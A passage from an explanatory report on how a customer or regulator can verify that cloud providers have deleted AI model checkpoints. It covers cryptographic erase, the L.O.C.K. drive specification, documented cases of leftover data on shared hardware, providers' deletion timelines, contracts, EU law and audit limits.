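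When the contract ends, the customer destroys its key-encryption key. The checkpoints in the storage service, including every replica, snapshot and backup of the ciphertext, become unreadable to anyone who has not kept the media keys that encrypted them. Destroying the key does not affect copies it never protected, such as the checkpoint on the local drives, a quantised version that someone exported to the serving cluster as plaintext, or a memory dump that a server saved after a crash.

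Instead of copying 14 TB, an administrator who wanted the model could have saved the 32-byte media key during that one restart and used it to decrypt the stored checkpoint years later.

The office module's log is still useful because it shows when the provider first received a media key and for which checkpoints, so the verifier knows which ones were exposed. It cannot show what the servers did with the keys afterward. If the log lists 40 requests for a checkpoint, the provider had 40 opportunities to keep that checkpoint's key, any one of which would have been enough.

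If the customer encrypted an old checkpoint in its own office before uploading it as an archive, and never gave the provider the key or any readable copy, the provider has only ever had ciphertext. Destroying the key then makes all the provider's copies permanently unreadable, and the verifier only has to establish what the customer did with the key. This is about as close as any deletion method comes to supporting the claim about all copies. It works for archives but not for training or serving, which need plaintext, unless hardware isolation can keep that plaintext from the provider.

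### When the drive looks after its own keys

Many drives automatically encrypt everything they store. These self-encrypting drives have a clear advantage over encryption software because the controller can directly erase the location where the key is stored, but the buyer has to trust the manufacturer's firmware to do so.

Meijer and van Gastel (2019) showed in *Self-encrypting deception* that this trust can be misplaced. They reverse-engineered the firmware of several popular Crucial and Samsung drives. On some, the user's password had no cryptographic connection to the encryption key, so someone who altered the firmware could read the data without the password. When a user set a password on the Samsung 840 EVO, the drive wrote a newly protected copy of its key to flash memory, but the older unprotected copy could survive.

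These were consumer drives, now long out of date, and the researchers were mainly testing whether a thief could read them. But a leftover key would also defeat cryptographic erase. Chandramouli and Hibbard's list of questions for manufacturers includes what happens to the earlier copy of the key when a user turns on a password.

Cloud companies currently destroy drives by default because they generally don't trust cryptographic erase and similar drive functions, according to a drive-security specification from CHIPS Alliance (2025), an open chip-design organisation. A provider that offers a verifier a drive's cryptographic erase as proof of deletion may therefore be using a method that its own industry has been reluctant to rely on.

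### L.O.C.K. and its signed report

That specification is for L.O.C.K. (Layered Open-source Cryptographic Key-management), a design from the Open Compute Project, in which technology companies share data-centre hardware designs. When Huffman and Prewitt (2024) introduced it, they complained that drive encryption varies in quality, that auditing it is "a chore" and that fixing it after deployment is "herculean". L.O.C.K. is meant to give cloud companies enough confidence in cryptographic erase to reuse drives instead of shredding them.

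L.O.C.K. keeps the media keys out of the drive's ordinary firmware. A separate security block inside the drive generates them and passes them directly to the encryption circuits. The design is open, so outside experts can examine it. CHIPS Alliance also expects each product that uses the design to undergo a security review of how the manufacturer integrated it.

All the media keys on a drive depend on two other secrets, called epoch keys. The soft epoch key is in rewritable storage such as flash. The hard epoch key comes from a random number stored in fuses, which are circuit elements that the drive can change only once. The drive erases this number by blowing every fuse that holds it. Destroying either epoch key makes all the data on the drive unreadable. But fuses avoid the problem Meijer and van Gastel found, because their contents are never moved in a way that leaves stale copies.

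The drive has room for four to 16 of these random numbers, so it can perform only that many hard erasures. After the last one, its owner can switch it permanently to a mode in which nobody can erase the hard epoch key. The drive remains usable and reports that it is in this mode. A customer who wants a hard erasure at the end of a rental should therefore check the drive's state at the start.

A verifier can request a signed report on the drive's epoch keys. The request includes a nonce, a fresh random number that the report must contain, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The hard epoch key's state comes from code that runs at startup, before the updatable firmware loads, so compromised firmware would have difficulty falsifying it. For the soft epoch key, the security block repeats whatever state the drive's firmware supplies, so a verifier should insist on a hard erasure.

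Such a report would be much better evidence than a completion code or a technician's signature, because the provider could not produce it just by editing a log. The verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer's hardware and the certificates behind the report's signature, and would need the provider's storage records to know which drives held the weights.

Destroying an epoch key erases the whole drive, so it does not suit a drive that several customers share. L.O.C.K. can instead tie a media key to an access key that a single customer holds. The customer sends the access key in a form that only the security block can open, and the drive never stores it permanently. Once the customer destroys the access key and the drive loses power, the drive cannot load that media key again.

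The customer can also use a nonce to test whether it has the right access key. But the ordinary firmware controls which media key encrypts which part of the drive, so a successful test does not show that the access key protects the customer's files.

Trusted Computing Group's *Key Per IO Security Subsystem Class SSC Specification FAQ* describes another way to separate customers' data, in which each customer supplies its own media keys. The drive doesn't store these keys permanently, so it loses them when the power goes off. L.O.C.K. can support this too, but it mixes each supplied key with a secret held by the drive. Erasing that secret therefore makes the data unreadable even if someone outside has kept the supplied key.

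None of this stops the provider from copying files while the drive is unlocked. The specification's threat model covers attackers who steal drives, take them apart, run their own firmware on them or rent a virtual machine on the same server. It does not cover an operator who reads the weights through the normal interface and saves them elsewhere. Even a perfect L.O.C.K. report therefore supports only a claim about the data on that drive.

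L.O.C.K. is not yet in products. When CHIPS Alliance published version 1.0 of the specification in September 2025, nobody had written the security block's firmware. In October, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced a chip design that implements L.O.C.K., developed by Microsoft with Google, Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their storage products.

Version 1.0 left the format of the signed report to the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body that was working on fuse-based erasure under the name Hard Cryptographic Purge. In August 2026, the group published *TCG Storage Feature Set: Epoch Key Purge* (Trusted Computing Group, 2026), which appears to be the finished version of that work. It had published its commands for customer-held access keys in April 2026, in *TCG Storage Feature Set: Media Encryption Key Multiparty Authorization* (Trusted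 Computing Group, 2026).

Certification is further behind. A CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October conference lists a talk by two Samsung employees on "ongoing compliance efforts" to meet FIPS requirements. None of these announcements mentions a drive on sale that includes L.O.C.K. A customer negotiating a contract now could ask for such drives when they become available, but a rental that ends in early 2027 will almost certainly still be on hardware that cannot produce the report.

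## What has been found left behind on shared cloud hardware?

Drives cannot yet sign reports of their own erasure, so much of the outside evidence about deletion in the cloud comes from people who rented a machine and looked for traces of the previous customer. Most of them needed only an ordinary account. They were looking for data remanence, meaning data that stays physically present after its owner has deleted it or given up the storage.

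### Virtual disks at four hosts

A customer who rents a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) also gets a virtual disk, which the provider allocates from space that earlier customers may have used. *Assessing Cloud Node Security* (2011), a white paper from the London security company Context Information Security, warned that some major providers, which it did not name, were putting clients' data at risk in this kind of arrangement.

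The providers' names came out a year later. According to Computer Weekly's *Investigation reveals serious cloud computing data security flaws*, Context had tested Amazon, GigeNET, Rackspace and VPS.NET, and had found earlier customers' data on disks from Rackspace and VPS.NET. Silicon UK reported that the data included fragments of customer databases and system information that could have helped an attacker take over other servers. Security World Market's *Could Cloud security technology put information at risk?* (2012) adds that the newest fragments were less than a week old. The fragments turned up at random, so an attacker could not have used the flaw to target a particular customer.

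Context reported that Rackspace had long been overwriting disk space with zeros when a customer gave it up, but that the operation did not always work. If an auditor had asked Rackspace whether it wiped disks between customers, the company would presumably have said yes in good faith.

The repair took about a year. Thousands of existing virtual servers already had fragments of other customers' data on their disks, so proper wiping protected only new customers. Rackspace cleaned the affected disks or moved the customers to different virtualisation software. Context then retested the system and found no leftover data. Rackspace said it knew of no case in which anyone had viewed or misused a customer's data.

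VPS.NET said it had fixed the problem too, but gave Context no details. It used software from OnApp, as did more than 250 other providers. OnApp responded with an optional feature that fills a disk with zeros after use. Its chief visionary officer, Carlos Rego, told Computer Weekly that zero-filling puts a lot of stress on the systems and that some low-cost providers might not be able to afford it. OnApp did not track how many providers installed the patch, according to Computerwoche's *Some cloud providers have "dirty disks"*, so even OnApp could not have told a customer which providers were still affected.

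Amazon and GigeNET passed Context's test in 2011, but a 2019 George Mason University thesis, *Detection of Cross-Instance Cloud Data Remanence via Sector-Level Differential Analysis*, found leftover data at Amazon and at a university's cloud. Earlier investigators had searched for fragments that obviously belonged to somebody else. The thesis instead compared the supposedly empty space on several virtual machines with the files in the provider's other ready-made server templates, and found blocks that matched. A match means that the block came from another machine, but not that it held anyone's private data. The thesis shows how much a clean result depends on what the tester knows to look for, but it doesn't prove that Context missed something, because Amazon's systems may have changed between the two tests.

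### DigitalOcean turned off its wipe

In December 2013, researcher Jeffrey Paul created a new virtual server at DigitalOcean, a US cloud provider, and found a previous customer's data on it. The Brooks Review's *So You Thought DigitalOcean Was Great?* (2013) quotes him as saying he had read someone else's error traces, web logs and customer tokens (strings that work like passwords).

It was DigitalOcean's second such episode that year. A forum thread, *Digital Ocean, sharing customer data?*, quotes a *Wired* report from April 2013 that data might be leaking between customers. DigitalOcean responded to that first episode by wiping the disk whenever a customer destroyed a server. According to the company's *Transparency Regarding Data Security*, the wiping slowed the service down as it grew, so the company made wiping optional and left it off by default. It did not email customers who managed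 their servers through its programming interface about the change.

Many of those customers used software libraries that sent the commands for them. One such library, Libcloud, never sent the wipe instruction when it destroyed a server, according to a bug report filed with the software company Red Hat (Gupta, 2014). Its users could have left their data readable without knowing it.

DigitalOcean at first denied that any customer data had "leaked" between accounts, arguing that a customer who had not asked for a wipe should consider the data "not sensitive". Two days later it called the episode "absolutely a mistake on our part". By then it had restored wiping as the default, a change it made the day after the story made headlines, according to VentureBeat's *DigitalOcean fixes security issue for its cloud*.

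*DigitalOcean not destroying droplets securely, data is completely recoverable*, a mirrored copy of the discussion thread that started the affair, includes a reply that appears to come from the company. According to the reply, DigitalOcean had been keeping an image of each paying customer's destroyed server for 24 hours in case the customer had deleted it by accident, and would stop doing so for anyone who asked for a permanent wipe. The mirror is a weak source, though the practice it describes is sensible. If the reply is accurate, the next tenant could have found the disk completely wiped while DigitalOcean still had a copy of the data.

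### Deleted files inside server images

Leftover data can also be passed on in a copy of a disk. Amazon lets customers save a server's disk as an image and publish it so that others can start identical servers. Balduzzi, Zaddach and colleagues examined more than 5,000 of these public images between November 2010 and May 2011 for *A Security Analysis of Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud Service* (2012).

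Researchers ran a standard recovery tool on 1,100 randomly chosen Linux machine images from Amazon's cloud. They recovered deleted files from 98 per cent of the images, 28.3 GB in all, with between six and more than 40,000 files per image. The files included 293 Amazon certificates and access keys and 232 private keys for logging in to other machines. An official image published by Amazon contained 8,996 recoverable deleted files.

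Most of these images were made by copying a disk block by block, as three of Amazon's four methods for creating them did. The copies included blocks that the file system had marked as free but not overwritten, so the publishers unknowingly made public the contents of files they had deleted.

After Balduzzi and colleagues reported the problem in June 2011, Amazon checked the images from which they had recovered data and began checking all the others. It was still working on a way to prevent such recoveries when they published. The numbers therefore reflect conditions in 2011, but copying a disk block by block is still an ordinary way to save it. If the developer of the trillion-parameter model deletes a checkpoint from a training machine and an engineer then saves that machine's disk as a template for the next cluster, a block-level copy could contain most of the checkpoint, even though the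 checkpoint would not appear in any file listing.

### GPU memory

For AI developers, the memory inside a GPU matters at least as much as disks. In *LeftoverLocals*, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), who worked with the security company Trail of Bits, tested 11 devices with GPUs from seven makers. They found that on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, one program could read data that another had left in "local memory", a small, fast working area that the GPU's processors use during a calculation.

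An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a graphics card for desktop computers, leaked about 5.5 MB of data each time it ran a program. Answering one query with a seven-billion-parameter language model takes many such runs, which leaked 181 MB in total. Sorensen and Khlaaf used this data to identify which open model the victim was using and to reconstruct its answers, with a few wrong, repeated or missing words. They had replaced one routine in the victim's software with a more typical version to simplify the demonstration.

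The leak exposed conversations more than models. The fragments of weights were enough to identify a publicly available model, but far too few to rebuild a private one. The spy program also had to share the GPU with the victim while the victim was using it, so the flaw did not let a new tenant read a previous tenant's memory.

Some AMD drivers already wiped local memory after each program, but they used a separate program to do it. A spy's program could run between the two and read the data before it was wiped. Rackspace's wipe also failed to protect data.

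By 1 February 2024, Apple had fixed the flaw in its newest processors and apparently in some older devices, though a MacBook Air with an M2 chip was still vulnerable when Sorensen and Khlaaf retested it in January. Qualcomm had released a patch for some devices, while AMD's devices were still affected and the company was looking into possible fixes. Google had also found the flaw on some GPUs from Imagination, a British chip designer, which had then released a fix.

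NVIDIA, whose GPUs dominate AI data centres, said its devices were not affected, and the one NVIDIA card in the test showed only zeros. Earlier academic work had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs, and Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect those findings are partly why NVIDIA now clears the memory. They also thought many cloud systems were probably safe, because providers tend to give each customer a whole GPU or a physically separate part of one. They could not confirm this because providers publish so little about how these systems work.

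### Programmable chips

Some cloud providers also rent out FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), chips whose circuits a customer can rearrange by loading a design. *Security Risks Due to Data Persistence in Cloud FPGA Platforms* (2024) found that data stayed in the ordinary memory attached to an FPGA after a new user had taken over and reprogrammed the chip. The tests used the Open Cloud Testbed, a publicly available research cloud. The remedy is to clear the memory at each handover, which Amazon's FPGA service, F1, already did.

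*Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone who rents a chip can recover an earlier user's data even after the provider has erased all the digital data. A transistor that holds the same value for a long time wears slightly, and a 1 wears it differently from a 0. The wear slows the signals that pass through it by a tiny amount. The later renter can time those signals and infer which value was held there.

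Drewes and colleagues tried this on Amazon's F1. Acting as the earlier customer, they held a random 64-bit value on 64 wires for 200 hours. Then, acting as the next customer, they timed the wires for another 25 hours. Only the wires that had carried a 1 recovered from the wear in a recognisable way. The effect was faint. In related experiments, the timing of the longest wires changed by 10 or 11 trillionths of a second on a new chip in the laboratory, but by at most two on the well-used cloud chips.

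The attacker must get the same physical chip and know where the secret was in the earlier customer's design, and the secret must have stayed there for a long time. Stealing a large model this way is impractical, since a terabyte of weights is eight trillion bits. A 256-bit encryption key is a more realistic target, and recovering one could undo a cryptographic erase.

The team notified Amazon in July 2022. They recommended that providers keep returned chips out of the rental pool for days or weeks so that the traces fade, and that customers regularly change or move any secret they store on a chip. They doubt that manufacturers can eliminate the wear, so a software update does not fix this problem as it could a forgotten wipe.

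### Newer AI clouds and whole rented servers

Tests of rented AI hardware in 2026 found many leaks, mostly between tenants using the machines at the same time. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe four months of testing on 32 clusters at 25 "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out GPUs. On some clusters they could read other customers' data, and at one provider they ran their own code on another tenant's machines (both accounts were theirs). Most of the causes were ordinary, such as outdated software and misconfigured networks. The providers either confirmed in writing that they had fixed the problems or let the team check.

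*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a subtler leak in NVIDIA's GH200, a data-centre module that joins a GPU to a conventional processor and can be divided into partitions for different customers. By timing how quickly the module moved data, a customer in one partition could tell which language model another customer was running and estimate the length of a prompt to within about five tokens. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not regard them as a security issue.

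Neither kind of leak involves leftover data. Both still matter to anyone verifying deletion, because if a neighbour copied the weights during the rental, the provider could not delete that copy and might not know it existed.

Researchers have found leftover data in main memory, though on personal computers rather than rented servers. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested programs that run language models locally. They recovered users' prompts from memory after the model had finished answering, because the software had made several copies of each prompt. Clearing the memory removed many of these copies but not all. A cloud provider that wanted to clear a server's memory without switching it off would also have difficulty finding every copy.

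Large AI developers often rent "bare metal", meaning whole physical servers with no virtualisation layer. The next customer reads the local drives directly, so the provider cannot rely on virtualisation software to hide what is on them. A whole server also has more places that need cleaning. Eclypsium's *Revisiting Bare Metal Server Security in the Age of AI* describes Cloudborne, a weakness the security company found in 2019. An attacker could rent a server and alter the firmware of its management controller, a small separate computer used to run the server remotely. If the provider did not reinstall that firmware, the alteration survived into the next rental. Cloudborne concerned malicious code rather than customer files, and Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but it is a real case of a provider cleaning the drives between customers and missing another component that can store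 data.

### Drives that leave the building

Drives eventually leave the data centre, and any that haven't been wiped or shredded may end up for sale. According to ITPro's *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data*, the erasure-software company Blancco bought 200 used drives at random and found personal information on about 67 per cent of them and sensitive company data on 11 per cent. Somebody had already tried to wipe 36 per cent of the drives with leftover data.

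Blancco profits when people worry about leftover data. A study by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law and has nothing to sell, found personal data on about one in ten second-hand drives, according to Silicon UK's coverage of Context's tests. The ICO's lower figure is probably the better guide to used drives in general, although the two studies may have searched differently. Neither study sampled drives from large cloud providers, which usually shred their drives.

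A provider can also go out of business before it deletes anything, and a deletion clause in a contract is not much use if the staff who would have carried it out have lost their jobs. ITPro's *Unwiped servers and drives from NCIX appear on Craigslist* reports that servers from a bankrupt Canadian computer retailer were put up for sale with their data intact. One held records of 3,848,000 orders. A seller said he was helping a landlord clear out equipment that the company had left in a warehouse.

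### Zeros for the next tenant

Providers usually deal with leftover data on shared disks by making sure a new tenant sees only zeros. A provider can overwrite the old data, either when the previous tenant leaves or just before the next one arrives. Or it can leave the old data in place and have the storage software track which blocks the new tenant has written to. If the tenant reads any other block, the software returns zeros without reading the disk.

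DigitalOcean restored the wipe and also put a tracking layer under its virtual disks, so that a new server could not read any blocks the wipe had missed. This layer protects customers from one another even when a wipe fails, but it also prevents tenants from noticing the failure. If Jeffrey Paul had repeated his test the next day, he would have found nothing, whether or not the old data was still on the drive.

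The provider's administrators have access beneath that layer, so they can read the physical drive, where an unwiped block still contains whatever the last customer wrote. Overwriting a flash drive can still leave old data in its spare capacity. Even on a bare-metal server, the drive's own controller may return zeros for data it has not yet physically erased.

A verifier could still look for leftover data by renting machines after the customer has left. The test would be more conclusive if the customer filled its storage with long random strings, known only to itself and the verifier, before giving it up. If a later tenant finds one of the strings, the provider's wipe has failed, even if its logs or certificates record a successful deletion. The verifier also wouldn't have to search through other people's data.

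A careless provider might well pass, though. Suppose a clean-up script failed on three of 4,000 servers, as in the earlier example, and the verifier rents 100 of the 4,000 at random. Even if every leftover is visible to a tenant, the chance of renting at least one of the three is only about 7 per cent. A 95 per cent chance would require renting about 2,500 servers. Few regulators have the budget for that, and the provider may already have rented most of the machines to other customers.

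Renting more hardware would not reveal whether a dishonest provider had kept a copy, because the next tenant of a properly wiped drive reads zeros whether or not a backup survives on another drive.

The published cases include only failures that somebody noticed, so nobody can tell from them how many failed wipes went unseen. Context, Paul, and Balduzzi and colleagues each found problems that the provider had missed or underestimated, which is a good argument for letting outsiders test. However, the tracking layers that have since made tenants safer have also made failed wipes harder for tenants to find.

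## How do cloud providers delete data, and what do auditors confirm?

Renting the machines afterward reveals little, so a verifier also has to rely on the provider's description of its deletion process and on the auditors who check it. Google Cloud (2024) publishes such a description, with a time limit for each stage.

### One deletion request at Google

Suppose the developer of the trillion-parameter model keeps its checkpoints in Cloud Storage, Google's object store, and shuts down its whole project on 1 January. Google signals every product that holds something under the project's number to suspend work, and aims to mark the data for deletion within 24 hours. A recovery period of up to 30 days follows, in case the customer made a mistake. Google then sends another signal to start the deletion, and repeats it if a product fails to acknowledge it.

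Deleting data from live systems generally takes about two months from the request. That usually allows for two rounds of garbage collection, in which the storage software reclaims the space that deleted data occupied. In most products, Google marks the space as available and overwrites it over time. In Cloud Storage, it also uses cryptographic erase, which can take effect sooner.

Backups take the longest to delete. Google makes snapshots of whole systems every day, week and month, and each one holds many customers' files together. Google waits for each snapshot to expire and then reuses the space. It commits to finishing within about 180 days of the request, or by 30 June in this example. If a regulator asked in March, Google could truthfully reply that the deletion was on schedule while its backups still contained the checkpoints. A verifier should therefore ask when the last backup expires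 and when Google destroyed the keys.

Google retires drives on a separate schedule. A drive stays in service until it fails a test or Google replaces it, possibly years after the customer left. Staff then overwrite it with zeros and check the result. If they cannot erase it, they crush or shred it. Google tracks each device by barcode and asset tag from purchase to destruction, so it should have the kind of register a verifier needs to look for missing drives.

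The customer sees very little of this beyond its files disappearing from the listing almost at once. During a recovery period, a customer who restores a file learns that Google still had it. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* describes one such period for individual files, which has lasted seven days by default since March 2024. After that, the customer sees no files whether the later stages worked or failed. Google's description doesn't mention telling the customer when the live copies or the backups are gone. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for the products' acknowledgements. These would still be Google's own records, but they might show that a product never responded.

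### AWS and Microsoft

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, keeps the content of a closed account for 90 days, and the customer can get it back only by reopening the account. Microsoft also keeps data for 90 days after a subscription ends, then deletes it, including cached and backup copies, no later than 180 days after the subscription ended.

| Stage | Google Cloud | AWS, closed account | Microsoft, ended subscription | What the customer can observe |
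|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking for deletion | Goal of 24 hours | Account closes within hours | Account has limited functions | Files or access disappear |
| Recovery period | Up to 30 days | 90 days | 90 days | Whether the data can still be retrieved |
| Removal from live systems | About two months from the request | After the 90 days, with no stated finish | Within 180 days | Nothing |
| Expiry of backups | Within about 180 days | No stated date | Within 180 days | Nothing |
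| Retirement of drives | On failure or replacement | At the end of the drive's useful life | When Microsoft decommissions hardware | Nothing |

An AWS customer receives an email confirming that the account has closed. If the account belonged to an organisation's group of accounts, a "CLOSED" label appears beside its name for up to 90 days. Both the email and the label describe the account rather than its data. The label disappears at about the time deletion is due to begin.

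AWS makes one exception to deletion for trails, which record activity in an account and can remain after the account is closed unless the customer deletes them first. These logs may help a verifier because they can show which files existed and who opened them. A customer that expects questions later should export its logs before closing the account.

Microsoft also offers a faster option that deletes user data three days after an administrator enters a lockout code. Microsoft's description of this option mainly covers office products such as SharePoint, so a developer that rents GPUs from Azure, Microsoft's computing cloud, should get any such promise in writing.

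Even a direct answer from the provider can be wrong. AWS support staff told an engineer that all his data was gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS user's data returned*. AWS later restored the data, and one of his databases had a backup dated several days after staff had told him this.

### What a specialist GPU cloud promises

CoreWeave rents GPUs to AI developers. Under its *Terms of Service* (2022), a departing customer has to request deletion, which can cover "all Customer Data (including existing copies)". CoreWeave can first allow a recovery period of up to 30 days. It promises to comply with the request "as soon as reasonably practicable" and within 180 days at most. The terms don't make clear whether the 180 days include the recovery period, so deletion could take up to 210 days. The deletion clauses do not promise a certificate of deletion.

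Large customers negotiate their own terms, and CoreWeave has filed two of these contracts with the US securities regulator, leaving out the passages it considers confidential. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, requires CoreWeave to "implement a zero retention policy in accordance with the Security Standards". Those standards are partly in an exhibit missing from the public filing, so an outsider cannot tell what zero retention involves. If OpenAI breaches the contract and CoreWeave ends it, CoreWeave may resell the servers or set them up for someone else, but only after removing OpenAI's technology and confidential information.

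The contract also recognises that OpenAI may test CoreWeave's security, but OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information. For equipment built to OpenAI's specifications, they are the confidential information of both companies. OpenAI therefore could not simply pass the results to a rights holder who wanted proof of deletion, although a court or regulator could compel disclosure.

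CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, from December 2023, provides for deletion on request, but the public copy omits the recovery period and the deadline. CoreWeave's liability for breaching confidentiality has no cap. A failure to delete falls under the privacy section, where liability is capped at an undisclosed sum. Under the contract, a breach of the privacy section does not count as a breach of confidentiality. The size of the cap may matter more than the wording of the promise to a provider tempted to neglect deletion.

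The published text of neither contract provides for a deletion certificate or an inspection by an outsider. The unpublished exhibits may do so.

CoreWeave's standard documents include a duty to certify deletion, but only for some personal data. CoreWeave's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) attaches the European Commission's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad. These oblige the recipient to delete the data at the end of the service "and certify to the data exporter that it has done so", unless the exporter chooses to have the data returned. They also let the exporter, or an independent auditor it appoints, inspect the recipient's premises, and a data protection regulator can ask for the results. The clauses apply when personal data leaves the European Economic Area for a country whose protection the Commission has not recognised as adequate, and no other legal basis covers the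 transfer. A developer that sends European personal data to a CoreWeave site under these clauses could demand a certificate and an inspection. The clauses give neither right to a US developer that stores only weights in a US data centre.

### Legal duties in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In a cloud rental, the customer is usually the controller and the provider the processor. Under Article 28(3)(g), their contract must require the processor to delete or return all personal data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses, and to delete existing copies. The processor may keep only data that EU or national law requires it to keep. Under Article 28(3)(h), the contract must also require the processor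 to supply the information needed to demonstrate compliance and to allow audits, including inspections.

A dataset of web pages or chat logs almost always contains personal data, so these duties apply to it. Whether they apply to weights depends on whether the model is anonymous. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. A developer that has told regulators its model is anonymous would undermine that claim if it then invoked Article 28 to have the weights deleted.

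The Data Act, an EU regulation, covers weights more directly. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, and it makes it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider. Under Article 25, the contract must give the customer at least 30 days to retrieve its data, and must guarantee full erasure of the customer's "exportable data and digital assets" afterwards. The customer can also ask for erasure without moving to another provider.

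Exportable data includes the input and output data that the customer's use of the service generates, and digital assets are things the customer has a right to use independently of the provider. Weights that a developer trained on a rented cluster seem to fit both definitions. It is less certain whether training data does, because the definition of exportable data excludes material protected by a third party's intellectual property rights. A provider might argue that this excludes other people's books in the training data, although a licensed copy could still count as a digital asset. The Act requires a guarantee of erasure but no certificate or audit to confirm it.

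CoreWeave's *Data Act Addendum* (2025) applies these rules to customers in the EEA whose orders date from 12 September 2025 or later. They can leave on two months' notice but still owe the full price of their orders, and they must export or delete their data themselves before the service ends. The addendum excludes any service CoreWeave has customised for the customer. The Act's exemption for custom-built services removes certain duties but not those in Article 25, so CoreWeave's exclusion appears to go further than the law allows. Large AI clusters are often customised, so the exclusion could affect many of them.

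In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data but leave Article 28 unchanged. It would also exempt some customised cloud services under older contracts from most of the Data Act's switching rules, but this exemption would not cover rented infrastructure such as GPU servers. Anyone drafting a contract now will need to check whether the EU has adopted the package and in what form.

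### What a SOC 2 or ISO audit tests

When a customer asks for proof of good practice, a provider usually offers an audit report. The most common in the US is SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2), which follows criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The provider describes its controls (the procedures it uses to meet its commitments), and an independent accounting firm examines them. For a Type I report, the firm examines the design of the controls at one date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether they operated over a period, typically by examining a sample of occasions.

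ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its list of controls includes deleting information that is no longer needed and disposing of equipment securely. A certification body uses sampling to check that the organisation has assessed its risks, chosen suitable controls and follows them, and it checks again each year.

If a provider closes 10,000 accounts in a year and the auditor examines 25 of the closures, the chance that the sample includes a particular developer is 0.25 per cent. If deletion failed for 20 of the 10,000, the auditor would have only about a 5 per cent chance of choosing at least one of them. When deletion is automated, auditors often test it once and then check that nobody changed the software without authorisation. They may also accept a record that the deletion job ran, without examining the drives.

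AWS's *Data Center Controls* says that external auditors "may perform testing of media disposal", depending on the audit programme. AWS says its auditors check more than 2,600 requirements throughout the year. This makes them more likely to notice a badly run disposal process, but a drive that still holds a departed customer's files may be years from disposal.

The assurance is also general by design. In AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), the public counterpart of its SOC 2 report, the company's managers confirm "to the best of our knowledge and belief" that their controls provided "reasonable assurance" over 12 months. The report covers Bedrock, the service through which AWS offers other companies' AI models, but the foundation models "are not included in the design of the controls". AWS may have meant only that the audit does not assess how the models behave,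 but a verifier still could not rely on the report as evidence about those models' weights.

The period covered by a SOC 2 report may also end before a customer's data is deleted. AWS issues these reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, and its spring 2026 report covered April 2025 to March 2026. If AWS keeps to this calendar, a customer that closes its account on 1 January 2027 will reach the end of the 90 days on 1 April, one day after the period covered by the spring 2027 report ends. The customer would need the autumn report, which would cover the right dates but still contain no information about that customer's files in particular.

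A failure at AWS shows that audits can leave deletion problems for customers to find. According to Sharma (2024), citing a Business Insider story based on an internal document, AWS made significant changes to its deletion process after Apple pointed out a problem. A passage posted on GitHub by korniko98, in *[Contribution] AWS deletion policy issue*, says that Apple noticed unusual activity around its closed accounts in early 2023 and asked AWS to investigate about 2,200 of them, all closed for more than 90 days. AWS found almost 2,000 pieces of content or metadata that it had failed to remove. The figures are second-hand, but in this account a customer raised the problem, and few customers are as well equipped as Apple to do so.

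A verifier that needs evidence about one customer can ask for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, in which an accountant carries out steps the parties have specified and reports the findings. The steps might include tracing 50 named checkpoints through the provider's storage index, backup catalogue and key logs. This costs more than downloading an existing report. The accountant would still depend on the provider's records, but would search them for the files in question.

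### Guidance written for AI

Governments and standards bodies have begun to mention the disposal of models as well as data. The UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13th and last principle covers disposal. Under this principle, developers and system operators who transfer a model or training data should securely dispose of their own copies. If they retire a model, they should securely delete the relevant data and configuration details. In both cases, they should involve the "data custodians", the people or organisations that control permissions for the data.

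ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025, and by early 2026 it had become a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard sets out what must happen but does not specify an erasure technique or any proof for an outsider. A company that only rents out hardware is not clearly a developer or a system operator under the standard, so a customer that wants its provider to follow it should write that into the contract.

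In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, UK, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on AI data security. They advise organisations to erase drives that have held AI data before reusing or retiring them. They suggest cryptographic erase, block erase or overwriting, and refer to NIST's guidelines for details. This is ordinary drive sanitisation, and it does not cover checkpoints in a shared object store.

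The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, gives more detailed guidance on how auditors should work. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of security controls for AI, with separate guidance for different kinds of company. It keeps a requirement from the alliance's older cloud matrix to dispose of data so that no forensic method can recover it. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which covers companies that develop models, says auditors should obtain existing reports such as SOC 2 Type II and confirm that they cover the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A verifier can make the same check in an afternoon and may find that the cluster in question was never part of the audit.

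Under the guidelines, auditors should also obtain a complete inventory of the models a developer created or modified during the audit period, and compare it with training logs and deployment systems. They should check that the developer signs its weights and checkpoints and tracks their versions. The auditors then examine only a sample of the models, and the inventory will not list the replicas and snapshots that the provider's storage system made. But whoever audits the provider could use the inventory to identify which files to trace, and the developer can prepare it before the contract ends.

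## How far have certificates of deletion been checked in practice?

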